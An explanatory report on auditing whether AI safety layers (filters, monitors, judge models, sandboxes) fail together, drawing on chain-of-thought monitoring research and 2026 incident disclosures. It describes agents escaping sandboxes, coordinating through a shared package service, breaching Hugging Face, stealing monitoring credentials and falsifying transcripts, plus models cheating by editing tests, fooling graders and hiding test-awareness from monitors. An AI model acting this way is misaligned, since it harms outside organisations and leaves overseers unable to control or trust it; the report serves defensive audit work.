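Halving the filter's own error rate would only reduce this to just under 2%. Building the monitor on a different base model would reduce it to about 1.5% if the second model's blind spots were equally common but unrelated to the first's. The company would have to test whether they are. The easiest repair is to make the gateway withhold answers whenever a check doesn't respond.

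The example starts after refusal training has failed. If the company had also built the assistant from B, the blind spot might have caused the harmful answer. The auditor would then have to add refusal training to the graph, with B beneath it.

### When training changes what the monitor sees

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can check this text for signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends investing in such monitoring, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

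Part of the fragility comes from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, a grader (often another model) scores each attempt, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Suppose a model cheats on a programming task and writes in its reasoning that it will change the test instead of fixing the program. A grader that reads this gives it a low score. The model could earn a better score by not cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it, and training can reinforce either. In the second case, the scores improve and the monitor's alarms stop, so training and monitoring both seem to be working even though the model still cheats.

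This dependency is hard to find in a list of components because the grader runs during training, while the monitor may run months later on a different computer. The auditor has to trace both what the monitor needs to run and what influenced the text it reads.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Under one guideline, automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use.

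#### Lapses at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have accidentally exposed this reasoning to graders. Anthropic disclosed its most recent lapse in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes and also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error affected a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's episodes.

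Redwood, an AI safety research group, thinks inspecting 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have revealed the larger error. That error affected 8% of episodes, so the chance of 100 examples including at least one faulty episode is more than 99.9%. The smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would have required at least 30,000 examples.

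Redwood also suggests a form of fault injection in which an auditor changes only the reasoning in a recorded episode and checks whether the score changes. Running this test on every type of training task could catch faulty tasks too rare to turn up in a random sample. Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process for catching such faults would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. It adds that Anthropic's risk report does not rely heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, so the lapse weakened a less important part of the company's safety argument.

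The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built an automated system to look for it and found that graders had read the reasoning in past training runs for several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. Before the scan, the lack of reported lapses at OpenAI was weak evidence that none had occurred.

OpenAI found no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and its measure of how well monitors could detect misbehaviour stayed fairly constant. It also retrained one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and saw no effect on that measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts that serious damage was unlikely, but describes a case that OpenAI's published evidence would miss. A model might mention a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected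 episodes, or about 15 in a million of all episodes, and receive a lower score each time. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) In a very large training run, this might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal without changing OpenAI's overall measure of monitoring.

#### Links that remain after the graders stop looking

Hiding the reasoning from graders removes the most direct link, but Redwood points out that rewarding only a model's answers can still affect how it reasons. Developers also sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, so a new model may inherit a habit of leaving things out. The ancestry row of the inventory should therefore include every model that supplied training data.

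OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked at how well models can solve problems without writing down their reasoning and how far they can control what they write, both of which can make monitoring harder. Better base models and some architecture changes improved reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control. OpenAI calls these imperfect proxies but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. An auditor should therefore measure what the monitor can detect in each new model, even if the developer can prove that no grader saw the reasoning.

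### Whether alignment techniques share failure modes

Refusal training is itself often a combination of techniques, and developers may count each one as further protection. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe through training or design:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another model's ratings, guided by written rules.
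- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on labels from a less capable supervisor.
- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then alters them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger one on the combined result.

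For each technique, they asked whether it might fail under seven conditions. "Cost" means developers won't accept the expense or loss of performance. "Capability" means an AI system's ability is very high or increases suddenly. "Deception" means models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned, and "collusion" means AI systems cooperate to defeat oversight. "Emergent misalignment" is broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow training, for example on insecure code. "Evaluation" means judging how well a task was done is not much easier than doing it. "Generalisation" means good behaviour in training doesn't carry over safely to new situations.

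| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
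| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

"Yes" means the technique is vulnerable. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation is high-risk, because these cheap techniques share almost all their weaknesses. They recommend more research on Scientist AI, on combining debate with representation engineering, and on how models generalise from alignment training.

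An auditor can read the table as a list of possible common causes. Five conditions could defeat all three of RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation. Two conditions, deception and generalisation, could defeat both RLHF and representation engineering, so adding one technique of a different kind to RLHF removes more shared conditions than adding two of the same kind. Adding debate as well would leave only generalisation, but Dung and Mai know of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general system.

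The entries are judgements based on arguments and other researchers' work, not results from a common experiment. Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Some entries also conflict with the paper's text, where Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and that capability is a failure mode for Scientist AI. If deception and collusion are counted, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two and looks much less promising.

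A "yes" also means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, so two techniques with the same entry might still fail on different occasions. The comparison leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which Dung and Mai consider promising partly because they work so differently. An auditor could add rows for a particular stack's filters, monitor, sandbox and reviewers, and replace each judgement with test results as they become available.

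### STPA on a tool that contains a language model

STPA, which analysts use to look for unsafe commands and missing feedback, suits an AI safety stack because they can treat the model as one controller among several without explaining how it works inside. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a working tool that uses language models to help engineers with hazard analysis. The researchers built the tool themselves, then treated tools of this kind as the system under analysis. Their controllers were the language model, the validators, a voting system, the gate that controls what the tool exports, and the engineer on call.

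They argue that the unsafe behaviour of interest belongs to the tool around the model, so replacing the model would not remove it. For the gate's command to export an analysis, an STPA table would cover what happens if the gate gives the command before the validators finish, or after a vote in which every voter made the same mistake. Assessing the second case requires the inventory, because voters adapted from one model may well agree on a wrong answer.

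The study is useful as a demonstration but weaker as an independent check. The researchers had a group of advanced models run the tool on its own design, so the analyst and the system under analysis could have the same blind spots. The tool also serves engineers rather than the public, which makes it a simpler case than a general assistant with a full safety stack. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) considers an AI agent inside an AI company, but as a scenario rather than a running system.

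### What does not transfer from nuclear and aviation audits

At Turkey Point, reviewers could compare the sequencer's logic with what it was supposed to do. But no developer can write a complete specification of which requests an assistant should refuse, and the model's behaviour comes from training, not from rules a reviewer can trace line by line. OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration partly for this reason. It doubts they can easily match the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that is hard to foresee.

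Preckshot's method handles this problem better, because an auditor can assume that every model adapted from B fails at once and see what remains. In the invented stack, nothing would then stop a harmful answer, but a sandbox or a fixed rule that blocks payments above a certain amount might still stop an agent's harmful action.

The method needs evidence that a failure stays inside its block. Unlike a broken relay, a capable agent might try one route after another through a barrier. *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that OpenAI therefore has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. These tests need repeating whenever a stronger model arrives, because it may be able to escape a sandbox that contained the previous one.

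Testing is also less reliable when a system can recognise a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but didn't write this in its reasoning. Researchers found these suspicions by examining the model's internal activity, and a monitor that read only the written reasoning would have missed them. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, running more of the same tests won't correct the resulting error. Even when a model suspects nothing, test conditions never perfectly match actual use. OpenAI acknowledged this mismatch in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), after limited internal use revealed failures that its evaluations had missed.

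Frequent model changes make it harder to reuse earlier results in the way CloudCanary does. The assistant, filter and monitor may all be built on the same base model, so replacing it means rechecking almost every claim. Even if only the assistant changes, a monitor tested on the old model's reasoning may not recognise warning signs in the new one's. A developer that replaces any of these models should test the assistant, filter and monitor together again before relying on the old results.

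## Measuring whether AI safety layers miss the same cases

The joint miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that every layer in a stack fails to stop. An auditor can measure it by running every layer on the same labelled dangerous cases and counting those that all the layers miss. The auditor can then compare this rate with the product of the layers' separate miss rates.

To measure whether layers miss the same cases, every layer has to judge every case, including those an earlier layer would have blocked. Operating logs seldom contain all these judgments, because cases blocked by the first layer never reach the later ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

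### One set of rules and four judges

An AI agent can delete a database or publish a password in a single step, so developers often check each action before it runs. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five such checks on 1,119 labelled actions. The correct response was to block 560 of them, allow 379 and give a warning for 180. One check was 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges: Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

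| Pair of layers | Separate miss rates | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% (about 8 cases) | 1.3% (7 cases) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% (about 6 cases) | 5.2% (29 cases) |

Opus missed 59 dangerous actions. The rules caught 52 of these, while Haiku caught only 30. An independent layer with Haiku's miss rate would have caught about 53. Each judge missed about half of the actions the other missed, which gives a beta factor of about 0.5, well above the 0.3 ceiling in the hardware scoring method.

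### Equivalent independent layers

Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of equivalent independent layers, *n*:

n = ln(P_joint) / ln(g)

P_joint is the joint miss rate, and *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For two layers, *g* is the square root of their product. The formula gives the number of independent layers, each with miss rate *g*, that would let through as many dangerous cases as the real stack. For Haiku and Opus:

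- g = √(0.1054 × 0.1054) = 0.1054
- P_joint = 29/560 = 0.0518
- n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = −2.96 / −2.25 ≈ 1.32

The second judge therefore added about a third of what an independent layer would. The 95% interval for *n* is 1.16 to 1.49. The rules and Opus scored 2.06, slightly better than independence predicts.

A score above 1 doesn't always mean that two layers catch more than the better one alone. Suppose one layer misses 50% of cases and another misses 5%, all of which the first also misses. The first layer adds nothing, but *g* is about 0.158 and *n* is about 1.62. Yang therefore reports a floor beside each score, which is the score the pair would get if the other layer also missed every case the better layer missed. The floor is 1.00 for Haiku and Opus because they missed the same number of cases.

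The score also doesn't measure how many dangerous actions a layer catches. The rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions in a set of cloud-computing and identity cases that they did not target. Even if its misses are independent of its partner's, a layer with that miss rate lets through about half of the dangerous actions its partner misses.

A layer's own accuracy is an equally poor guide to what it adds. Yang took each possible group of three from the four judges and counted how many of the group's misses the rule layer or the remaining judge would catch. Over the four groups, the rules caught 86 and the remaining judge caught 22. Adding a pack of cloud rules reduced the rule layer's misses by 20% but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A developer who tested only the rule layer would have thought the pack was a clear improvement.

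### What Yang's result leaves open

Yang detected no link between the rules' misses and the judges' misses, but did not establish that the two fail independently. Seven joint misses in 560 cases are compatible with a true joint-miss rate from about 0.5% to 2.6%. No pair of rules and judge passed the test for independence that Yang had set in advance, mostly because there were too few joint misses.

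The paper is a preprint by a single author, who also wrote the reports that introduced the rule layer and the test cases. The developers had tuned the rules on 129 of the dangerous cases and added rules after seeing failures among another 344. Removing the added rules barely changed the scores for the 344, which is reassuring. The results were less reassuring on another team's collection of risky computer commands, where each layer missed most of the 558 commands that Yang analysed. For the pairs of rules and judge, the overlap in misses was about midway between complete overlap and the level expected if the layers failed independently.

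The results also depend on whether referring a dangerous action to a human, instead of blocking it, counts as a miss. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. If referrals count as catches, as in the table above, it missed 1.4% of them. If referrals count as misses, it missed 9.8%, and its accuracy drops from the best of the judges to ordinary. Yang reports that this choice reversed five conclusions, though some only became stronger or weaker. A referral protects people only if a reviewer responds in time, and Yang had no data on reviewers. Auditors should therefore calculate the results both ways until someone has tested the human reviewers too.

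Yang also couldn't tell how much of the judges' overlap came from a weakness they share and how much came from cases that are hard for any judge, which is the cause Eckhardt and Lee modelled. Yang rated each case's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it. Difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess joint misses, depending on which layers were used for the rating and how referrals were counted. The joint miss rate is the same whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on it, because replacing one judge with another developer's model may not help with cases that all such models find hard.

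### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Two larger studies from 2025 suggest that the overlap isn't limited to Yang's judges. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection, of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. The researchers also found correlated errors when 20 models rated 1,800 résumé-job pairs.

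Models from the same company agreed more, but only by about two percentage points in the first collection and seven in the second. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. An auditor can't turn these percentages into joint miss rates, because they don't measure how often both models are wrong. When two filters that can only allow or block both fail on a case, they always give the same wrong answer.

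Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so agreement alone proves little. Their measure is:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

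The measure is zero for models that agree only as much as their accuracy predicts. It also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without showing the judges an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a more capable Llama model 67%. A monitor might be similarly lenient towards an assistant built on a related model. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. These results come from questions with known answers, not safety decisions, and the researchers do not claim that similarity causes the leniency.

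#### The argument over difficulty

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenged both studies, the first of which Garg co-wrote, in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They reanalysed the first study's two collections of questions with a method from educational testing that gives each question a difficulty and each model an ability. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

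They then showed that this doesn't settle the matter, because the method infers difficulty from the models' own mistakes. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the method attributed the shared mistakes to hard questions and found almost no correlation. As they added models from other companies, correlation among the OpenAI models appeared. So if all the available models share a blind spot, the method will attribute the resulting mistakes to hard questions.

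Human answers offer a way round this problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli used their disagreement to estimate its difficulty. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Difficulty for humans explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent judges, or 13.5% with a finer grading of difficulty.

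This is better evidence of shared weaknesses than the 2025 studies provide, although some questions may be hard for every language model and easy for people. Kohli estimates that the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. That figure comes from a different formula and a majority vote, so it isn't comparable with Yang's 1.32.

#### Choosing judges that differ

Adding more judges doesn't help much. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 judges gave only about two effective votes by a similar measure. Using a judge from another vendor doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek and, with referrals counted as misses, pairs that included it scored 1.26 to 1.34, close to the 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models.

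Choosing judges for their differences worked better. For panels of five and seven, Li and colleagues replaced at most two strong but redundant models with weaker ones that made different mistakes. Diversity rose by 25% to 56% on their measure, and accuracy rose by up to 1.1 percentage points. A layer that works differently, such as fixed rules or a sandbox, is probably the more promising addition to a safety stack.

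### When an attacker adapts

Nobody in Yang's test was trying to defeat the layers. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, then adjust it until the judge also allows it. The measured rate therefore applies only to the cases tested and is not an upper bound on how often a determined attacker could succeed.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around a small open model, using automated attackers that adapted to each one. Out of 100 harmful requests, the attackers succeeded on many of the same ones whichever safeguard they faced. Repeated runs with no safeguards overlapped to a similar degree, and no pair of safeguards showed clearly more overlap than that. Without this comparison, the researchers might have concluded that the safeguards shared a weakness, when the attack and the requests produced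 the pattern on their own.

One safeguard, a classifier, reduced the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but it let through 19% of attacks from a different automated attacker with a thirtieth of the search budget. Wherever there were enough data to compare, combining the results for single safeguards underestimated how many attacks would get through the complete stack. It also predicted that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but the stack refused 83%. An auditor should therefore use paired tests to choose the layers, then attack the assembled stack.

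### Running the test on a real stack

The precision of the result depends more on the number of joint misses than on the number of cases. The table gives rough 95% margins, and its last column assumes a true joint miss rate of 1%.

| Joint misses observed | Margin of error on the joint miss rate | Dangerous cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±62% | 1,000 |
| 30 | ±36% | 3,000 |
| 100 | ±20% | 10,000 |
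| 400 | ±10% | 40,000 |

Finding no joint misses in a small sample can be especially misleading. The rules and a judge never failed together on the 129 dangerous cases the developers used for tuning. By the rule of three from the Shuttle example, the true rate of joint misses could still be as high as about 2.3%, which is more than we would expect if the two failed independently.

The correlation between layers' errors needs to be calculated separately for dangerous and harmless cases. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) points out that overall agreement mixes these two correlations, which may differ. The errors also combine differently, because a dangerous action gets through only if every layer misses it, while a single layer can block a harmless one. Two independent layers that each block 5% of harmless actions together block almost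 10%.

The cases should come from outside the sets that developers used to build or tune the layers, and some should come from another team. Some should also be ambiguous. Yang excluded 31 of 224 actions from the cloud and identity set because two sources disagreed about the correct label, so the set probably contains fewer borderline cases than real use would. The auditor should also remove notes that give away the answer. When Yang showed the DeepSeek judge the human-written descriptions of the actions in that set, the judge's misses fell from five to none.

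Labels and verdicts can also vary between runs. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent identical material to their automated grader more than once, and its verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded differed in 4.7% of comparisons. Repeating a sample of the judgments shows how much of an apparent difference between layers is noise, and a person should check the cases where the repeated judgments differ.

Finally, the auditor should record which model answered each request. Yang asked for Claude Opus 5, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field in the response that named the model. The older version judged 79% of the dangerous cloud and identity cases but only 32% of those in the tuning set, so a comparison of Opus's results on the two sets would partly have compared two models.

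The model version can matter a great deal. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged four of the 379 harmless ones, while Sonnet 4.6, in a later run, missed 21 and wrongly flagged 76. Some of that difference may come from how Yang delivered the tasks, because an earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6 had 38 misses and six false alarms. The record should therefore include the instructions, settings and batch size as well as the version. The overlap between judges was much steadier than their separate miss rates. With referrals counted as misses, pairs of judges had overlap scores of 1.22 to 1.44 in the main test and 1.20 to 1.37 in the later run.

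## What AI incidents revealed that earlier reviews had not

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed failures in their own safety testing. Nuclear plants have collected this kind of operating experience for decades, and the AI disclosures can be analyzed the same way, by asking which independence claim was false, who had a chance to check it and whether an audit could have found the problem. Like the nuclear event records, the disclosures can't be used to measure how often reviews succeed.

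### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access, but agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

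All the sandboxes installed software packages through one internal service. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that many of them also used the same credential for it. Agents could leave notes for one another in the service, and its flaws gave them a route to the internet. Two independence claims therefore relied on this one service: "No agent can influence another agent's test" and "An agent that breaks out of its sandbox still can't reach the internet." One agent did break out of its sandbox. The network controls blocked it as intended, but it then got around them through the package service.

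An auditor could have identified the shared dependency without finding the flaws, which nobody knew about beforehand. An inventory with a column for each sandbox would have shown the package service in every column. Following Preckshot's method, the auditor would then have assumed that the service had failed and checked what still kept the agents apart and offline. The breach suggests that the remaining safeguards, if any, were inadequate.

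#### Warnings before the breach

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the message board again, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

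On 4 July, heavy agent activity brought the package service down, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential and blocked the route they knew about. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Early the next day, less than 48 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents were on the internet again. OpenAI had repaired one flaw but kept the dependency. Turkey Point's engineers did much the same in 1994, when they replaced two relays but left the defective logic in place.

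Human review failed partly because information did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July, although responders had seen it in June. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not connect the breach to its agents until 20 July, after an alert about activity inside OpenAI's network.

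Less than three hours after that alert, agents read 956 secrets from a central store, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised it. The store was another shared dependency. An auditor should ask where a monitoring tool's credentials are stored and whether the systems it monitors could access them.

#### How training connected the layers

The internal research model behind most of the attack had trained during the period when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that the model's training had sometimes rewarded it for exploiting infrastructure meant to be off limits. This behaviour became more common during part of one training run.

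A gap in containment had therefore weakened another layer of protection, the model's alignment. Rebuilding the package service couldn't undo what the model had learned, and the agents soon found a new way to leave messages. An auditor should ask whether a boundary held during training before relying on the trained model to respect it.

The test gave many agents the same reason to misbehave. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of them were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On average, each appeared there about 47 times as often as each of the other tasks. Checking that every task had a solution would have removed a common trigger without any change to the sandbox.

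#### Disagreements between the two investigations

OpenAI says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already produce the answers to their tasks but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. If METR is right, hiding the solutions would do little to stop such agents.

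The investigators also differ on whether the agents' records are reliable. METR found that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions or results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the two may be describing different logs. METR's finding is more specific, although the cases it noticed were small tests and the preparations for them remained visible. A monitor and a later investigator may both rely on the same transcript, so an auditor should compare it with a record the agent can't change.

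METR's own analysis also had a shared dependency, because its team used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material and agents running that model had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledges that its automated searches missed some tampering. Repeating a sample of the searches with another company's model would have helped show whether GPT-5.6 Sol had missed behaviour it was itself prone to.

### Tests left open to the internet

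OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. All three took place in test environments run by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about had left the connection open.

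The false claim was "We can switch off the model's cyber safeguards because the environment will contain it." A tester could easily have disproved this by trying to open an outside web page from the machine Claude was going to use. Anthropic and Irregular both had the opportunity, and Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between them.

The misconfiguration also weakened the model's judgement, which should have been the next layer of protection. Claude had read that there was no internet access, so it often treated real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic at first thought this made the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

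A later assessment by Anthropic revised that view. Its researchers replayed parts of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So correct instructions would have removed one shared cause but would not have made this model a dependable backup for the sandbox.

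The same mistaken belief could also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and found that the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. The cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three incidents. This suggests that the filters would complement the model's judgement better than a monitor that depends on the model's account of its situation. However, Anthropic ran these tests after it knew what the safeguards had to catch.

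#### The incident the first search missed

Anthropic's first internal search missed some transcripts from evaluations with internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting records for an outside review by METR, which had not yet begun. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

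The fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic when the earliest known case was from April, and said there was no indication that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That criticism seems fair, because the search began only after another company's disclosure, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

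#### One testing company and three developers

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given its Muse Spark model internet access. ComplexDiscovery notes that OpenAI's case was separate from the Hugging Face breach.

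Hiring an outside tester can make an evaluation more independent of the developer, but competing developers' evaluations may still depend on the same tester. An auditor at Meta could have found the open connection with a simple test. The auditor would also have needed to know whom the other two developers had hired to see that one supplier's mistake might affect all three. A regulator could ask each developer for a list of its evaluation suppliers and compare the lists.

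The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a different kind of incident in August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model went outside the test's limits, including by trying to influence real software maintainers. The institute said the attempts failed and that no model had escaped its sandbox. The failure was in the model's behaviour, so checking the sandbox would not have prevented it.

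### A filter that was not connected

Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. These filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, published by ai.rud.is (2026), reports that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively changed one of its risk ratings.

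Here the false claim was "Every conversation passes through the filter." Better accuracy tests would not have exposed the problem, because they measure what a filter does with the messages it receives. If a share *s* of dangerous requests bypasses a filter that misses a share *m* of the rest, the real miss rate is:

s + (1 − s)m

If the filter misses 1% of dangerous requests in testing, but 2% of such requests bypass it in use, the real miss rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3%. An auditor could look for such gaps by sending a harmless marked message through every route to the model, including those for contractors and staff, and checking that each one appears in the filter's log.

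### What earlier reviews had found

In earlier reviews, Anthropic had found milder forms of the behaviour behind its incidents. Its system cards, which describe a model's tests and known problems, had reported models justifying questionable actions and pursuing tasks recklessly. In one business simulation, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices even though it had previously called the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer for users' credentials.

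Reviewers had also found problems in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February after seeing signs that the model was learning to fool its graders. In April it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including some that rewarded cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use.

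None of this warned Anthropic that its models might behave so badly on the real internet. The company had never tested them on a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no solution inside the permitted area. Turkey Point's original reviewers had left a similar gap.

Anthropic has since built a test with these features. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. Auditors can now test for this combination, but the results don't give a reliable rate of harmful actions in real systems.

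Outside testing before release has also helped. Anthropic said that testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK institute "materially improved the security of our systems". Anthropic had to make the repairs, so its account is useful evidence, but it doesn't show how many problems the testers missed.

### How much outside reviewers could see

Readers of a published risk report can question its reasoning but are unlikely to discover a disconnected filter. METR had much better access at OpenAI, where three investigators spent six days on site and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of computing credits provided by OpenAI.

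The investigators could not run the main model involved in the attack, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR said the report noted any removal that was important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that some drafting decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, but two further visits gave METR more complete data and led it to revise its report substantially.

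For an audit of independence claims, the investigation's scope was a bigger limitation than the redactions. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs. METR's investigation is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did, but it provides no outside check that the new safeguards would fail independently of one another. METR has argued for wider investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the planned repairs would address them. The Decoder reports that METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

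METR's later agreement with Anthropic comes closer to that. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the incident period. Employees may also share confidential information. This should let investigators look for related failures that Anthropic has not identified.

### What the companies changed

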